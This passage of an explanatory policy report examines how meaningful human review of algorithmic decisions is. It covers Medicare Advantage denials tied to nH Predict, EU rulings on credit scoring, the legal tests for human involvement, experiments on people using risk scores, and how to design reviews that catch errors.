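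A report by federal inspectors at HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, gives firmer figures for a related decision, whether to approve admission to a nursing facility. It covers requests made in June 2024 to 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The companies refused 12 percent of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals.

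| For every 10,000 denials | Alleged in the Lokken case | Federal inspectors, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,710 |
| Appealed but not reversed | 2 | 90 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Reversed, as a share of all denials | 0.2% | 17% |

The two reversal rates look similar, but the inspectors' figures are far more informative because many more people appealed. The companies themselves reversed at least one denial in six.

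These figures concern admission, not the length of a stay, so they do not measure nH Predict's errors. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for advance requests in May 2023, a year before the period the inspectors studied. Of NaviHealth's refusals that were appealed, 97 percent were reversed, a higher share than the average, but if UnitedHealth is right, the algorithm was not used in those refusals.

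NaviHealth has also refused most requests for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals, for which it does not use nH Predict. Becker's, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, reports that the company refused 73 percent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 percent of those for rehabilitation hospitals.

### What a reversal measures

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, a 2026 analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, suggests that an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the case from an independent reviewer, because a ruling for the patient could lower the plan's official quality rating. Reversing denials costs the insurer little when few people appeal.

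UnitedHealth's record fits this explanation. According to Becker's, the company reversed 99.7 percent of its nursing-facility refusals that were appealed. Either almost every patient who appealed had a sound case, or the company had little interest in defending its decisions. Across all the companies, patients won only 36 percent of appeals over long-term hospitals and 43 percent over rehabilitation hospitals, both of which cost more per stay than nursing facilities.

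An unsuccessful appeal does not prove that the insurer was right, because a later appeal may succeed. In 2020 UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing-home care a couple of days after the end of the 15-day stay that an algorithm had predicted. She had a broken leg, and her doctor had ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, so staff were moving her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals. A judge then found that she was still "a safety risk" and ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay the bill, which had reached almost $40,000.

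AHA's *OIG* (2018), a notice from the American Hospital Association, reported that insurers reversed 75 percent of their appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, long before the dispute over nH Predict. A high reversal rate can continue for years because it costs the insurer little when most denials still stand. The figures alleged in the Lokken case imply that 9,982 of 10,000 denials stand, and the inspectors' figures put the share at about 83 percent. Patients who win an appeal still face a delay, which KFF puts at five to six days on average.

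Appeals could become an even weaker check if insurers learned to predict them. The Senate investigators found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A company could use such predictions to correct likely mistakes before anyone complained, or to find patients who would not complain. The investigators do not say in their summary whether UnitedHealthcare did either.

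To learn the real error rate, someone has to review denials that nobody appealed. The closest review so far is an earlier inspection described by the physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022), in which experts judged 13 percent of advance denials to be mistaken. That figure covers many kinds of care and does not show the error rate for nH Predict. Medicare could randomly select 400 of naviHealth's decisions to end a stay and give independent physicians the medical records without the predictions. If they found an error rate of 13 percent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

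### Rules about who may deny care

In 1987 a US federal court held in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients have a right to be assessed on the facts of their own cases, and that Medicare's contractors may not deny claims by unauthorised blanket rules. Since January 2024 a federal rule has applied the same principle to software. Medicare Advantage insurers must decide what is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, and may not use an algorithm that ignores them.

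The Medicare agency told STAT that a tool may help predict a length of stay, but that the prediction "alone" cannot be the basis for ending care. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. The agency can fine insurers that break the rules, though the fines are usually too small to matter to them. It can also stop insurers from enrolling members, but it rarely does.

Two states have similar requirements in their insurance laws. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars algorithms from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Those decisions are reserved for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. An algorithm also may not base its result solely on data about groups. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, using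 independent medical judgement and without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Neither law is likely to help patients like Walter, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The two laws mainly protect people with other private insurance.

Words such as "alone" and "solely" leave a large loophole. The medical director in Walter's case cited the predicted stay but also asserted that she had recovered, so the director could claim not to have relied on the prediction alone. A physician's signature does not guarantee much thought either. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit, described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, allege that another insurer, Cigna, had a system that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

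Sending a case to a physician can make approval less likely. Until November 2023, naviHealth's internal rules barred front-line staff from approving skilled care for most people who already lived in a nursing home. Their requests, such as for daily therapy after a broken hip, had to go to a physician, and two staff members told STAT that the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth disputed this and said that complex cases needed a physician's expertise. In June 2024, after those rules had ended, the federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole still refused 40 percent of requests for skilled care from nursing-home residents and 11 percent of those from everyone else.

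Regulators could test whether physicians rely on a prediction. They could take several hundred closed cases, add a predicted stay of 17 days to a random half of the files and 27 days to the rest, and ask naviHealth's physicians whether each patient still qualified for care on day 18. If UnitedHealth's account is right, the physicians will find that about the same share of patients qualified in both halves.

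## Credit scores and the legal test of a human decision

UnitedHealth says that physicians decide when a patient's care ends and that its algorithm only estimates a date. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument when a woman complained about a refused loan. It said that it had supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on the score strongly enough.

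### The SCHUFA case

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU describes how a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which facts it had counted or how heavily, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

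The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A computer had clearly produced OQ's score, and being refused a loan is serious enough to count. The difficult question was whether a score is a "decision" when a bank still has to approve or refuse the loan.

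The Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score largely determines the outcome. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

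This kind of scoring is therefore unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provides that authorisation, which the German court seriously doubted. The ruling did not ban credit scores or find that OQ's score was wrong.

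The CJEU also did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court took its description of the banks' behaviour from the referring court. A refusal rate alone does not measure reliance, because staff might have refused most of the same applicants without the score. Similarly, the 95 percent acceptance rate in Spain does not prove deference.

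The ruling may also matter for systems that only choose whom to check. In April 2024, the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the data protection authority about automated tools that select tax returns and benefit claims for checking (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). In the childcare benefits system, new applicants whose claims the model had selected could wait months for a first payment. Under the CJEU's reasoning, there is a good argument that such a selection is already a decision, whatever the official later concludes.

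### The explanation owed to the applicant

A second case concerned what people can find out about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. A commentary on the case, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), says her credit score was in fact good. She could hardly work out what had gone wrong without knowing how the agency had reached its result.

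The CJEU ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarises the ruling as requiring the company to explain its algorithm but not to disclose it.

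An explanation of this kind would have helped Irene, the applicant for a rent deposit. If the fund had told her, "Your score would have been 22 percent without the second debt," she would have known which entry to check, and might have recognised at once that the debt belonged to another woman. A list of 300 weights probably would not have helped her. But an accurate explanation of one score does not show whether the formula is any good. Even if all the fund's scores were twice as high as they should be, it could still give every applicant a clear and truthful account of how it calculated her score.

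### Four laws and one bank clerk

Tom, a hypothetical bank clerk, reviews loan applications. His screen shows a credit agency's score and two buttons, approve and refuse. He has two minutes for each applicant, and he refuses 98 percent of those with low scores, including Nadia. Whether the bank can claim a human decided her application depends on where she lives.

| Law | What makes human involvement count | What depends on it | Date of application |
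|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The article does not define it. Under the regulators' guidelines, it must be more than a token gesture, and the person must consider all relevant data and have the competence and authority to change the decision. | Without it, the decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The organisation using it must choose people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. | Human oversight is compulsory for every high-risk system. | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
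| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There must be "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. | Without it, most decisions are lawful, but the person can comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. | Without it, people are entitled to notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, an opt-out. | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology |

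Tom very probably fails the GDPR test. He has the formal authority to approve applicants, but he can't consider all the relevant data because he sees none of it. The 2 percent of low scorers he approves don't help the bank's case, because nothing on his screen except the score distinguishes them from Nadia, so he can't have picked them for their circumstances. The agency's position is also weak, because its low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases, which the CJEU found decisive in SCHUFA.

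Under the UK Act, the case against the bank is even simpler. The bank must take profiling into account, and this decision comes entirely from profiling, so Tom's involvement is hardly meaningful. The bank may still refuse Nadia automatically unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records. But the bank must tell her about the decision, let her respond, and arrange for a person to look at it if she asks. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change without a new Act.

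California's test is the most specific, and Tom fails its second part because he has no other information to analyse. But the test is of limited use to Nadia, because California's privacy law exempts data that financial companies collect under a federal privacy law, so many ordinary bank loans fall outside the rules. The rules would matter more if Tom were screening tenants. A business can also avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

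The AI Act is harder to apply. It treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but it covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which excludes a points table with rules written entirely by people. If the Act covers the agency's score, showing Tom only a number is evidence against both the developer and the bank, because it makes the score hard for him to interpret and its limits hard to know. But the two articles set no minimum time for a review and do not require overseers to see an applicant's file. A bank that gave Tom a training course and a page about the score's error rate could plausibly argue that it had complied, even if he still refused almost everybody.

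The duties were set to begin on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that by that spring the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both wanted the later dates in the table. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the final law contains those dates.

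Under the GDPR, the UK Act and the California rules, an organisation can avoid some of its duties by involving a human. If Tom's two minutes counted as human involvement, Nadia would lose her right under Article 22 to contest the bank's decision and have a person review it. The bank therefore has a reason to employ Tom whether or not he improves its decisions. The SCHUFA ruling limits this problem, because the agency's score can remain an automated decision whatever the bank's staff do. The AI Act's oversight duties apply even when a person makes the final decision, so an organisation cannot avoid them in the same way.

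### What the Dutch regulator looks for

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to describe real human involvement in more detail than the laws do. Its draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), published for consultation in March, starts from the EU guidelines, which say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". According to the draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which facts matter.

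The regulator's examples are mostly small errors that a person would notice quickly. A misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud, or an address is missing because the applicant lives at a protected one. Two minutes might be enough to catch either error in a full file, but Tom couldn't catch them from Nadia's score alone, even if he spent an hour on it. The regulator sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it says that review becomes less meaningful as the time shrinks.

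Formal authority is not enough either if staff are afraid to use it. Polish job centres told staff in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made to an unemployed person's profile. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely made corrections. If Tom's bank asked him to justify every approval but no refusal, his 98 percent would be easy to understand.

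In its draft, the regulator suggests that organisations count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for investigation. It is sensible to treat Tom's figure the same way, because if low scorers at his bank default so often that only a very strong fact could justify a loan, a careful clerk with complete files might also refuse 98 percent. The regulator therefore proposes other checks, such as planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice, and having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. It also warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the system.

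The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the final version on 23 July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the document as practical help, with examples and questions for organisations to consider. Digital Policy Alert's short summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, makes it sound more binding than it is by describing it as a framework that requires competent reviewers, manageable workloads and genuine authority to override. A bank would not break the law by ignoring the document, but it would find it harder to argue that Tom's involvement was meaningful.

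The regulator has also drafted guidelines on explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the regulator sees an explanation as a way for people to check their data and use their other rights, including the right to have a person intervene.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception has to show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, which is difficult if a clerk could have made the decision. The proposal would let the bank use the exception even in that case.

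In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, objects that under this change a company could justify automation simply because it had designed its service around it. This is a fair description of the risk. But the present test gives lenders a reason to keep people like Tom. If the bank could openly automate the refusal, it would still have to let Nadia give her views, contest the decision and obtain human intervention, because the proposal keeps those safeguards. She might be better off than she is with Tom, provided the person who intervenes can see her file.

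The change is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the package. The Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and talks can begin only when it has (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text.

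### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

The legal tests are based on the assumption that a human decision is worth protecting. But formulas usually predict at least as well as people, and most of the bail judges who overrode a score made their decisions less accurate by doing so. Nadia may still want a person to decide, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

She may want to be heard because she has information that could change the result, such as a debt she has just paid off. But many people think the bank owes her a hearing even if it changes nothing, because a refusal affects her life and she should not have to accept it in silence. A hearing meets that need only if the listener can take account of what she says. If she telephoned Tom, he could sympathise, but he would have nowhere to record the repayment and no file to check it against.

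She may also want the bank to judge her as an individual. A score assigns her to a group of people with similar records and is based on the assumption that she will behave as they have. The CJEU noted that SCHUFA's method relies on this assumption. Nadia can reasonably object that she is not responsible for payments that strangers missed.

Finally, she may want someone who has to answer for the decision. In OQ's case the agency said the lender had made the decision, but the lender could not have explained the score. A named official who must give reasons cannot so easily refer her to someone else.

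### What Loomis won and lost

All three concerns came up in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report in which COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated Loomis a high risk. He mentioned this rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

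Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS kept the tool's weights secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. He also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, whereas the tool relied on data about groups.

The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even if he could not see how the company combined them. A judge may consider a score but must not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also carry a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular high-risk individuals.

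These conditions protect Loomis's interest in having someone answerable, since the judge has to give reasons in public, but they do less to show what influenced the judge. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Perhaps he was right, but a judge cannot easily know how he would have decided without seeing the score. The CJEU looked instead at what usually happens to people with low scores. Wisconsin could do something similar by comparing sentences for defendants just above and just below a COMPAS cut-off, since their records are nearly the same. If the group just above gets clearly longer sentences, the scores are affecting sentences, whatever reasons the judges give.

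### A right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan make the demand for individual judgement more precise in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022). They argue that even a highly accurate rule fails for some people through no fault of their own. A decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule suits a particular person, but must first take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. The more harm the decision could do, the more care they must take.

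Cen and Raghavan name harm, individualisation and uncertainty as things to consider. For a €10 phone contract, the possible harm is small, so a quick check of the customer's identity and debts may be enough. A refused mortgage or a prison sentence calls for a much more thorough check. Individualisation is how well the rule takes account of the particular person, for instance whether it can use the fact that both of Irene's debts date from a stay in hospital. Uncertainty remains even after the decision-maker has learned everything available. Knowing about the hospital stay might lower Irene's risk from 30 to 15 percent, but nobody can know whether she will be among that 15 percent.

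This proposal avoids a common weakness in the demand for individual treatment, which is that people also generalise from earlier cases. A clerk who trusts Nadia because she reminds him of a good customer is also judging her by a group, and a much smaller one. Cen and Raghavan ask how carefully someone has considered the possibility of an exception. A well-designed rule could provide some of that care, for example by sending any file with a disputed debt to a person instead of scoring it. Their standard is harder to apply than a calibration test, because courts would have to decide how much care is enough, and almost everyone whom a rule treats badly can find some way in which they are exceptional.

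### Huq's case for a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers whether a general right to a human decision is justified by arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, from the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or from harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies it. He thinks that a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

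Tom's work supports Huq's view. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 low scorers would repay their loans. Tom approves 20 of the 1,000, and since he sees only the score, his approvals are close to random. About eight of the 20 will repay, and the bank makes about 12 bad loans. The other 392 or so good borrowers are still refused. None of the 1,000 has had a chance to make a case to Tom, and he cannot give any of them a reason other than the score.

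People don't always do better on these points, even when they have more information, as the brief bail hearings showed. A formula is at least consistent, and it is easier to test for bias than a person's judgment.

But a right to calibration would not give Nadia everything she can reasonably ask for. Calibration is a property of groups. If low scorers default at exactly the predicted rate, the score is well calibrated even if Nadia's file contains another woman's debt. She needs a right to have the entry corrected and a person with the power to correct it. Calibration also does not settle whether the score predicts the right outcome or where the bank should set its threshold, and applicants are entitled to ask about both.

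Huq's argument is therefore strong against a right to human review of every decision, but much weaker against a right to request it. Tom spends about 33 hours on 1,000 low scorers. If a tenth of them contested an automatic refusal, the bank could use the same hours to give each of those 100 people 20 minutes with someone who had the full file. They would get a hearing and an individual judgement, which nobody gets from Tom's review. But people would have to ask. If they did so at the appeal rate alleged in the Lokken lawsuit, only two of the 1,000 would benefit, so the bank would have to make asking easy and review some uncontested refusals.

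Answerability must extend beyond Tom, because he did not choose the score, the threshold or the two-minute limit. In its draft, the Dutch regulator says that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone. It cites a warning from researchers, including Green, that organisations can blame reviewers for harm caused by the choice or design of the system. If Nadia asks why the bank refuses people at her level of risk, the manager who set the threshold should have to answer her.

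## What the cases share, and how to design a review that works

Tom, the invented bank clerk, could approve any loan, but he had no information to help him choose. Reviewers in the other cases had different combinations of information, authority, time and incentives.

| Reviewer | Knew beyond the score | Could change | Time | Rewarded or blamed for | Later learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prison officials, 2020 | Health, conduct, release plans | Not the cut-off, which denied priority to anyone above minimum risk | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
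| Bail judges | A few lines in a report | Any decision | A few minutes | Crimes by people they released | Some failures after release, nothing about people detained |
| Allegheny call screeners | The allegation and the family's full records | Most decisions, but some needed a supervisor's approval | Not reported | Not reported | Almost nothing |
| Dutch benefits officials | The parent's documents, but not the score or the reason for the check | The payment, not the selection | Too little to check every claim | Their agency had to recover money | Their own findings, which also trained the model |
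| Spanish police | The woman's account, witnesses, documents | The level, upwards only | Up to 72 hours under the current rules | Raising a level made work, accepting it gave cover | New attacks, if the woman reported them |
| NaviHealth case managers | The patient's condition | Could approve more days, not refuse them | Not reported | Keeping stays close to the prediction | Appeals, which were rare |
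| Tom | Nothing | Any decision, on paper | Two minutes | Not specified | Nothing about people refused |

### Checking a fact and beating a forecast

The bail judges and the child-protection staff are the only reviewers for whom researchers have measured whether review improved decisions. Most of the judges did worse than the score. The Allegheny screeners often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. In Colorado, where the score worked properly, children came to less harm when the teams could see it.

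*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the contrast by distinguishing three things that human oversight can achieve, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person notices that a particular output is wrong and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

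The Allegheny screeners mostly needed to detect errors, such as a foster placement that was in the family's file but missing from the score. The bail judges had a sound score, so they could improve on it only through synergy, by combining it with information it lacked, and they had very little of that.

Authority explains less, since the bail judges had plenty of it. Learning about outcomes doesn't separate the good reviewers from the bad either, because the screeners almost never heard what happened to the families. Incentives probably mattered a great deal at naviHealth, but nobody has measured how many patients would have stayed longer if their case managers had no target.

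This evidence is suggestive at best. A broken score is easier to improve on than a sound one, so the screeners might have done as badly as the judges if they had swapped jobs. The Dutch and naviHealth cases became well known because people suffered, which makes them a poor guide to how often such reviews fail.

### People with a score, and the score alone

Experiments can keep the cases the same and change only what the reviewer sees. In 2019, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people online for a bail task and 732 for a loan task, as reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Each participant read short profiles of 40 real defendants or borrowers and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss court, or that each borrower would default.

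Green and Chen assigned participants at random to six conditions. Some saw no score and some saw one straight away. Others made their own prediction before they saw the score, and then could revise it. A fourth group saw the score and then learned the outcome of each case. The remaining two groups got either an explanation of the score or a form already filled in with it. Each prediction earned

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

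where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 30 percent therefore earns 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if she defaults.

| Who predicts | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without a score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who see the score, then each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| People who see the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predict first, then see the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
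| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Somebody who always answers "30 percent" | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row follows from the share of people in each sample who had the outcome (32.3 percent and 26 percent) and is not from the experiment. Participants who simply saw the score did slightly worse than someone would by giving the same answer to every question.

Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best, but the gain over showing them the score straight away was small, about what Green and Chen would have expected from making the score 1 percent more accurate. Most of the improvement over people without a score was present in the participants' first guesses, which averaged 0.772 for bail and 0.799 for loans, before they saw the score for that case. They had apparently learned from the scores on earlier cases, and an official with ten years' experience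 might have less to learn this way.

The participants could not tell how accurate they or the score were. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), which reports an earlier bail experiment with 554 people, found that greater confidence was associated with worse predictions. It also found that when the score suggested a higher risk than people would have guessed, it influenced them 26 percent more strongly if the defendant was Black. Asking people for their own prediction before showing them the score seems to reduce this racial gap. In the later study, doing so cut the gap by about four-fifths in cases where the score was higher than the person's prediction.

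The participants were members of the public, not judges or loan officers. A more serious limitation is that the profiles contained the same facts that the formula used, plus race and gender in the bail task, so participants could not find a decisive fact that the formula had missed. The best strategy was to copy the score, and the more often people copied it, the better they did. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people add noise to a score, but they could not have detected the benefit of gathering new information, such as by phoning Irene.

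*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. This meta-analysis draws on 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone, which is a demanding standard. If a doctor is right 70 percent of the time and a program 80 percent, a combination that is right 75 percent of the time counts as a loss, even though it improves on the doctor alone.

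By that standard, the combinations did significantly worse on average, in the statistical sense. According to MIT Sloan, they were more likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people already outperformed the AI. The second finding fits the bail judges, who did worse than the algorithm to begin with. But averages over whole tasks can hide differences between cases. A caseworker may predict worse than the formula for 95 files in 100 and better for the five that contain a wrong entry, and a good design would direct her attention to those five.

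### Should the agency predict at all?

Before designing a review, an agency should ask whether it needs a prediction. New York's text reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth without predicting who would miss them. A reminder costs little and doesn't harm someone who would have come anyway, so a court can send one to everyone. A score is more useful when help is scarce, as police patrols are in Spain, or when the treatment harms people who don't need it.

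Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. An agency must then publish the justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it. If a system seems to need frequent overrides, Green says the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

A score can also change what reviewers care about. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many public decisions balance risk against other goals, so better predictions do not necessarily produce better decisions. Green reports that judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk in simulated bail and sentencing decisions when they saw a score, without realising it. A judge who would otherwise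 have considered a defendant's job or children may think mainly about the score.

The evidence for this step is indirect. It includes the difficulty of predicting many life outcomes and these changes in people's priorities. No study compares agencies that had to justify their predictions with agencies that did not.

### Which cases should people review?

Reviewing every adverse recommendation is an obvious starting point, because acting on one would harm someone. But the adverse result is not always a high score. In the Spanish police system, it is a low one. An agency that reviews only refusals will also never find the people it wrongly approved.

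Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, suggest matching the type of oversight to the level of risk. People would take part in individual decisions when the stakes are high or medium, and would monitor low-risk systems and step in when necessary. This is a sensible way to allocate staff, but it depends heavily on how the agency classifies its system. Kandikatla and Radeljić give financial fraud detection as an example where monitoring is enough. The Dutch tax authority might have put its childcare model in that category, although a check could cost a family all the benefits it had received.

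Their proposal classifies whole systems, but a team also has to choose which cases to focus on. The meta-analysis suggests giving the most attention to cases where the reviewer is likely to know something the score doesn't reflect. These include files with missing answers, disputed entries or an uncertain identity match, and those of people whose circumstances have changed since the last record. Nobody appears to have tested whether choosing cases this way corrects more errors than reviewing all adverse ones, though an agency could easily do so by using each method on half of its files.

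### What the reviewer sees, and when

The reviewer should record her own view before she sees the score. Green and Chen's experiment supports this, though the effect was small and the participants were not officials. The record also lets police forces like Spain's see how often officials abandon their own view after seeing the score.

Hiding the score completely is difficult in practice. If a caseworker receives only flagged files, she knows that every score was high. Mixing 500 unflagged files into 5,000 flagged ones hardly helps, since she can still assume that ten in every eleven files were flagged. Concealing the score properly requires a nearly even mix, which most offices could manage only for a small sample.

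After recording her view, the official needs to see the reasons for the score. Explanations did not make Green and Chen's participants more accurate, and Green cites other studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. But an explanation is of little use to someone who has nothing to check it against. An official can compare it with a bank statement or ask the claimant about it, so she should see the entries that most affected the score, with their dates and sources, and have access to the originals.

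The screen should also show whether information is missing because someone refused to give it or because nobody asked. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States. In Virginia, an officer interviews the defendant in jail as part of calculating the score. Some pretrial officers suspected that jail staff reported defendants as declining the interview to avoid having to arrange it. A judge may then assume from the missing score that the defendant refused to cooperate. One public defender said that such notes count against her clients, though they have nothing to do with whether someone will come to court. If the file recorded who had offered the interview and when, the judge could at least ask that person what happened.

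No experiment has tested this kind of display on officials. The best evidence for it is how the Allegheny screeners coped when they could open the original records.

### Five thousand flags a month

Reviewers need enough time to work out whether a decision should be changed, or the power to change it is of little use. Suppose a team of ten receives 5,000 flagged claims a month. If each member has 120 hours a month for reviews after meetings, training and leave, the team has 72,000 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per claim.

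A thorough review takes 40 minutes in this example. The reviewer spends 10 minutes comparing the entries with the original records, 20 minutes reaching the claimant and hearing her account, and 10 minutes deciding and writing down why.

| What the manager chooses | What follows |
|---|---|
| The same time for every claim | 14.4 minutes each |
| 40 minutes each, same staff | 1,800 reviews, with 3,200 claims left over every month |
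| 40 minutes each, no claims left over | 28 reviewers |
| 10 minutes for every claim, and 30 more for some | About 730 thorough reviews, 15 percent of the flags |

If the manager keeps all 5,000 flags and the ten reviewers and still wants no backlog, most claimants will not get a phone call, even if the policy requires a "full individual review". She could raise the threshold to cut the flags to 1,800, but the team would then miss some of the errors in cases below it.

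The last row may be the best use of the existing staff, but only if a ten-minute check of the records can identify the claims that need a call. The manager can test this by thoroughly reviewing 100 of the other claims. If 15 of those are wrong, the quick check is missing too much.

Reviewers' authority to overrule the system also needs protection. Staff should not face a target for agreeing with the system, as naviHealth's did, or have to answer to a ministry only when they change a result. Nobody has run an experiment that varies officials' time or authority and measures how many errors they correct. The evidence consists of cases where a lack of time or authority seems to have done harm.

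### Reasons for agreeing

Many agencies ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier, whatever the facts are. An agency can remove this difference by asking for a reason in both cases. Reviewers who agree with the system should write down what they checked, such as "called the nursery, which confirmed the hours".

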